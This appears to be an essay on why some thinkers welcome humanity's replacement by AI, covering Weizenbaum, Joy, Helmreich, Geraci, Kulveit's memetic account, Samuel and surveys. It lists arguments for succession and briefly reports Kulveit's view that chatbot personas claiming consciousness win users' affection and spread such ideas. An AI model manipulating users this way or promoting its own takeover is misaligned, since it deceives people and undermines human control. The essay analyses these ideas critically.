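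Pörksen told Weizenbaum that he did not see the purpose of the analogy to the Nazis. Weizenbaum answered that a German Jew could hardly avoid thinking of it, and that both the Nazis and Moravec degraded human beings and dreamed of a perfect new man. But Moravec, unlike the Nazis, included himself among those he degraded, and he wanted everyone to have a comfortable pension. Weizenbaum's warning about making the end seem bearable still does not depend on hatred. The word "children" may make the end seem more bearable than the word "meat" does, because it lets people accept their own replacement out of love.

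### Joy on the pleasure of invention

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked why so few of his colleagues were worried. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his own worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage describes people who gradually come to depend on machines so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy found it persuasive, then turned the page and discovered that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

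Joy found similar material in Moravec's book *Robot*, which compares humans in a free market full of robots to the South American marsupials that died out when competitors arrived from the north. He showed such passages to friends and flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis about them. Hillis, whose company had wanted to build a machine that would be proud of people, said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

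Joy offered several reasons for this calm. People were so used to scientific breakthroughs that they accepted the next one without question. Inventors absorbed in a discovery did not notice where it was leading, and nobody made money by publicising the dangers. He also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had felt the "glitter" of nuclear weapons and blamed a "technical arrogance" that overcomes people when they see what their minds can do. The physicists at Los Alamos had feared a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany surrendered.

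The best evidence in the essay is what Joy wrote about himself. As a student he stayed up all night programming, feeling that the software was already in the machine, ready for him to release. In the 1980s he read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which promised that tiny machines would make almost anything cheaply. The book gave him "a sense of calm", because if this future was on its way, he did not feel pressed to solve so many problems in the present. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed to find that he had largely forgotten its long section on the dangers. This is only one man's memory, but it shows a builder taking comfort in a future he thought inevitable and overlooking the part that might have disturbed him.

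Joy thought that people who downloaded themselves into machines would probably lose their humanity, and that the robots would "in no sense be our children". He gave little argument for this beyond saying that a robot's existence would probably be unlike a human's. His other explanations would apply equally well to pesticides or the atomic bomb. They help explain why engineers neglect a danger, but not why some of them look forward to being replaced.

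### Fathers and gods at Santa Fe

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich looked for an answer by studying artificial-life researchers in the early 1990s, mainly at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, a centre for research on complex systems. He watched them work, interviewed them and examined their programs, and he turned his dissertation into a book, *Silicon Second Nature* (University of California Press, 1998). Many of his subjects believed that their self-copying programs were actual life forms, according to a Publishers Weekly review of the book.

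One program Helmreich discussed was Tierra, written by the biologist Tom Ray. Ray "inoculated" a computer's memory, which he called the "soup", with a single program of 80 instructions that could copy itself. He named this program the Ancestor, and all the organisms that came to fill the soup descended from it. Helmreich saw in this an old picture of procreation, in which a father's seed gives the child its form and the mother is only the soil where it grows. The programmer also resembled the God of Genesis, who creates by speaking, and one researcher described himself to Helmreich as God to the universes he created.

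Helmreich's larger claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists who need to get ALife*, was that the researchers' ideas about gender, kinship, race, economics and the cosmos shaped the artificial life they made. His fieldwork gives some support to Weizenbaum's guess about men and creation, and "mind children" are also made without mothers.

Some of the vocabulary has a simpler explanation. Ray was a biologist, and biologists routinely inoculate dishes with bacteria. A hostile reviewer, in *Silicon Second Nature* (2001), understood Helmreich to be saying that bias polluted everything these researchers did, and had many objections. Ray's program would have copied itself whatever he thought about fatherhood. Helmreich's approach is more useful for explaining why someone would call such a program alive, or call himself its god, since the code settles neither question.

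His subjects also differed from Moravec, who saw intelligent machines as humanity's children. The Ancestor was the parent of other programs, as Samuel Butler's lever was the ancestor of other machines. A researcher could enjoy playing God to such programs without expecting them to succeed humanity.

### Geraci on the religious pattern

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied books instead of laboratories for his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI". He compared popular works by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found the same pattern in both:

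1. People feel alienated in a world where good and bad are at odds.
2. They expect a new and perfect world to replace it soon.
3. They expect to live there in new, purified bodies.

In the AI version, the mind is in conflict with a weak, mortal body, the new world is a universe full of computation, and uploading provides the new body. For a later book, Geraci did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had spent much of his career. He argued that such promises helped bring the field prestige and money.

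Some of what Moravec said fits Geraci's pattern very well. In the *Wired* profile that Elon University excerpts, he said robots were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are". His main forecast fits less well, because in the ancient texts God judges people and saves the faithful, whereas Moravec's machines take over without judging anyone, and most people die out. The pattern therefore explains the appeal of becoming a machine better than the appeal of being replaced by one.

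It is also hard to show that the AI writers took the pattern from religion. Anyone who fears death might hope for a better body and a better world, even without the influence of the Book of Revelation. In an earlier article, Geraci argued that Japanese roboticists, who work in a culture shaped by Buddhism and Shinto, care more about humanoid robots and less about minds without bodies. Comparing cultures is the right approach, but Japan also differs from the United States in its industries and its shortage of workers.

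The same method works just as easily on people who fear AI. Thelot (2026) applied it in *The AI Apocalypse* and found in their warnings a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a possible utopia. In this reading, superintelligence is often the Antichrist, and the researchers who might control it are the saviours. Thelot concluded that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

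That does not follow, since an accurate warning about nuclear war could have the same plot. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 failed or pending dates for the end of the world. That list is a good reason to distrust prophets, but most of the predictions came from religion rather than from evidence about something people were building. The list also could not include a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to add it.

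### Kulveit's five tensions

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, gave the most detailed explanation, and one of the most recent, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He treated successionism as a set of memes, ideas that spread from person to person and change on the way. He drew on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Two of a person's beliefs can also conflict, which causes the discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. If many people feel the same discomfort, an idea that relieves it can spread among them whether or not it is true.

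Kulveit listed five sources of discomfort about AI. He thought people would feel them more strongly as human-level AI came closer, and most strongly if they worked on it or knew those who did. He then described existing ideas that people could combine to relieve them:

- Humans are cruel, irrational apes who have ruined the planet, so losing them would be no tragedy.
- AIs may be conscious and deserve moral concern, so preferring humans is bigotry.
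- AIs are humanity's children and should naturally inherit the world.
- Succession is a law of history that nobody can resist.
- Strength and speed are beautiful, and the strong should replace the weak.

For the third of these, Kulveit quoted Moravec on "mind children" and Richard Sutton's remark that "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled." He listed the idea that AIs are our children among those that make the successor seem legitimate, but it could help ease all five tensions.

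| Tension in Kulveit's list | How thinking of AIs as children could relieve it |
|---|---|
| Builders know the risks but want to be the heroes of their own story | They become parents instead of villains |
| Obsolescence is sad | Parents expect their children to overtake them |
| The thought of extinction is dreadful | The family carries on |
| Nobody wants to be on the losing side of history | The winners are one's own descendants |
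| Progress has usually been good, but AI might not be | Each generation hopes the next will do better |

This may be why the comparison to children has lasted much longer than most forecasts about robots. The bootloader comparison relieves almost none of these tensions.

Kulveit admitted that people who build AI do not usually justify their work with successionism. They more often say that it is better for good people to develop AI first, that they must stay close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk is small. He also thought AI models had begun to spread milder versions of successionism. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and wins its user's affection is more likely to keep that user, who may then repeat its views about partnership between humans and machines.

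He said he would not examine "whether or not the claims of these ideologies are true", though he believed successionism was false and dangerous and gave some counterarguments in an appendix. In one, he accused successionists of defending the modest claim that some future succession might be good, then using it to support the kind of succession that will happen if nobody intervenes. In another, he used the same family feeling against the machines, arguing that most people want their own children to inherit the future. But most of the essay is about why the idea spreads, and he hoped that knowing this would help people resist it.

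### What such an explanation can show

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected in a comment below the essay. He thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom, and that he had notes on them but no draft.

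Such an essay would be easy to start. People who warn about AI get to be heroes who might save the world, and they know something terrible that most people have not grasped. This explanation fits less well than the one for successionism, because believing that everyone may soon die makes the dread worse instead of relieving it. Even so, the exercise shows how easily one can use this method to find a motive for almost any belief.

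Successionists explain their opponents' views this way too. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted on Slashdot, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier kept hearing from AI researchers that having children makes people excessively committed to the human species. These researchers were explaining why parents reject mind children, whereas Weizenbaum thought men welcomed them because they could not bear real ones. Both explanations could be correct without settling whether succession would be good.

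What an explanation like Kulveit's can do is change how much weight to give to the fact that clever people hold a view. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(they believe it | it is true) / P(they believe it | it is false)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that succession would be good, a 20% chance, and then learns that several famous AI researchers think it would be. If the researchers are three times as likely to believe this when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If they are equally likely to believe it either way, because the idea soothes them, the odds stay at 1 to 4. That explanation removes the researchers' opinion as evidence, but to lower the odds below 1 to 4, a critic has to answer their arguments.

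Kulveit's account also doesn't easily explain the idea's early history. Moravec wrote about humanity's intellectual progeny in 1978, when his robot needed hours to cross a room, so he is unlikely to have felt much guilt about bringing on the end of the world. Kulveit could reply that he was explaining why the idea spreads now, not where it came from, and that cultural evolution mostly reuses old material. In that case, his theory predicts that successionism will be more common among people who build AI than among people who understand it equally well but don't build it.

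In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery wrote that a large fraction of the AI safety community would accept humanity's replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI. This is some evidence against guilt as the explanation, because many of these people are trying to prevent a disaster and so have less to feel guilty about, though some work for the companies that build AI. They may have reached the view by reasoning about happiness and value, which Kulveit's theory allows but does not emphasise. Kulveit thought that philosophy can produce plausible arguments for almost any conclusion and that most people cannot tell the good ones from the bad. That is a fair warning, but it also applies to arguments against succession.

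### Samuel's call for a new humanism

In a May 2026 article for Vox, which opens at Dan Faggella's symposium on worthy successors, Sigal Samuel described successionism as an answer to a spiritual question about what people want to become. She thought that rebutting successionists was therefore not enough, and that anyone who found their answer repulsive needed a better one.

She began with a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one in each pocket, reading "I am but dust and ashes" and "The world was created for me." She thought that people who accept their own replacement had forgotten the second slip. Her explanation is kinder than those based on envy or guilt, since it treats successionism as humility carried too far.

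Samuel did not think traditional humanism could supply the missing answer. Its usual defenders look for fixed traits that make humans special, and accept technology that cures disease but not technology that enhances people. Her example was Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls on people to "remain profoundly human". She objected that humans have always changed. Farming changed their diet, which reshaped their jaws, and algorithms are now changing what they pay attention to. Successionists are right that people will not look the same in a million years, so humanists need a way to decide which changes to welcome.

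She drew on Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. In an interview, *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), Vallor agreed that people need a new humanism. She said the version inherited from the Renaissance and the Enlightenment was speciesist and had a gendered and racialised picture of the human being. Its ideal, in her view, was a rational individual who determines his own life and rises above the networks of care that hold communities together.

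Vallor's criticism partly supports Larry Page's accusation that Musk was speciesist, but it also suggests a reply. If care matters more than intelligence, a machine does not deserve to take over merely because it is cleverer. Putting care first also makes the comparison with children more demanding, because being a parent then means looking after someone for years, not just admiring what they achieve. But care does not by itself settle which changes people should accept. A mother might either refuse or agree to put a computer in her baby's brain out of care for the baby.

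### How common the view is

Journalists have described successionism's popularity differently. The *Wall Street Journal* essay, published in October 2025 and excerpted by Slashdot, called its adherents "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and their view "a niche position in the AI world", though one with influential believers. Samuel wrote in Vox that it was "not a fringe view" and was becoming highly influential. Both can be right if the group is small but influential. Lanier told the essay's writer that few people held the belief but that they were "positioned in stations of great influence".

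Some of the evidence for that influence is weaker than it looks, because people can want faster technological progress without wanting to be replaced. Samuel wrote that powerful figures in technology had come to support effective accelerationism. The investor Marc Andreessen had listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, had put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Guillaume Verdon's company. But in a passage of his manifesto that Kulveit quotes, Andreessen writes that people "will always be the masters of technology", which is close to the opposite of successionism.

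Surveys have mostly covered related questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. On one question, about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5%. This measures what researchers expect, not what they want, so Sutton and someone who dreads AI might both give a high number.

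The public appears to oppose building the machines that succession would require. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI. Yet 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed, which means many people who would rather not create such minds would still want to treat them decently.

Neither survey shows how many people would welcome succession. A survey that measured this would have to specify whether humans live on beside the machines, die out peacefully or are killed, and whether the machines feel anything, because many people would accept one of these futures and reject another. If 5% of AI company staff held the view, a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the figure to within about two percentage points. Getting honest answers would be harder, since the guests at Faggella's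 symposium knew their opinions were taboo.
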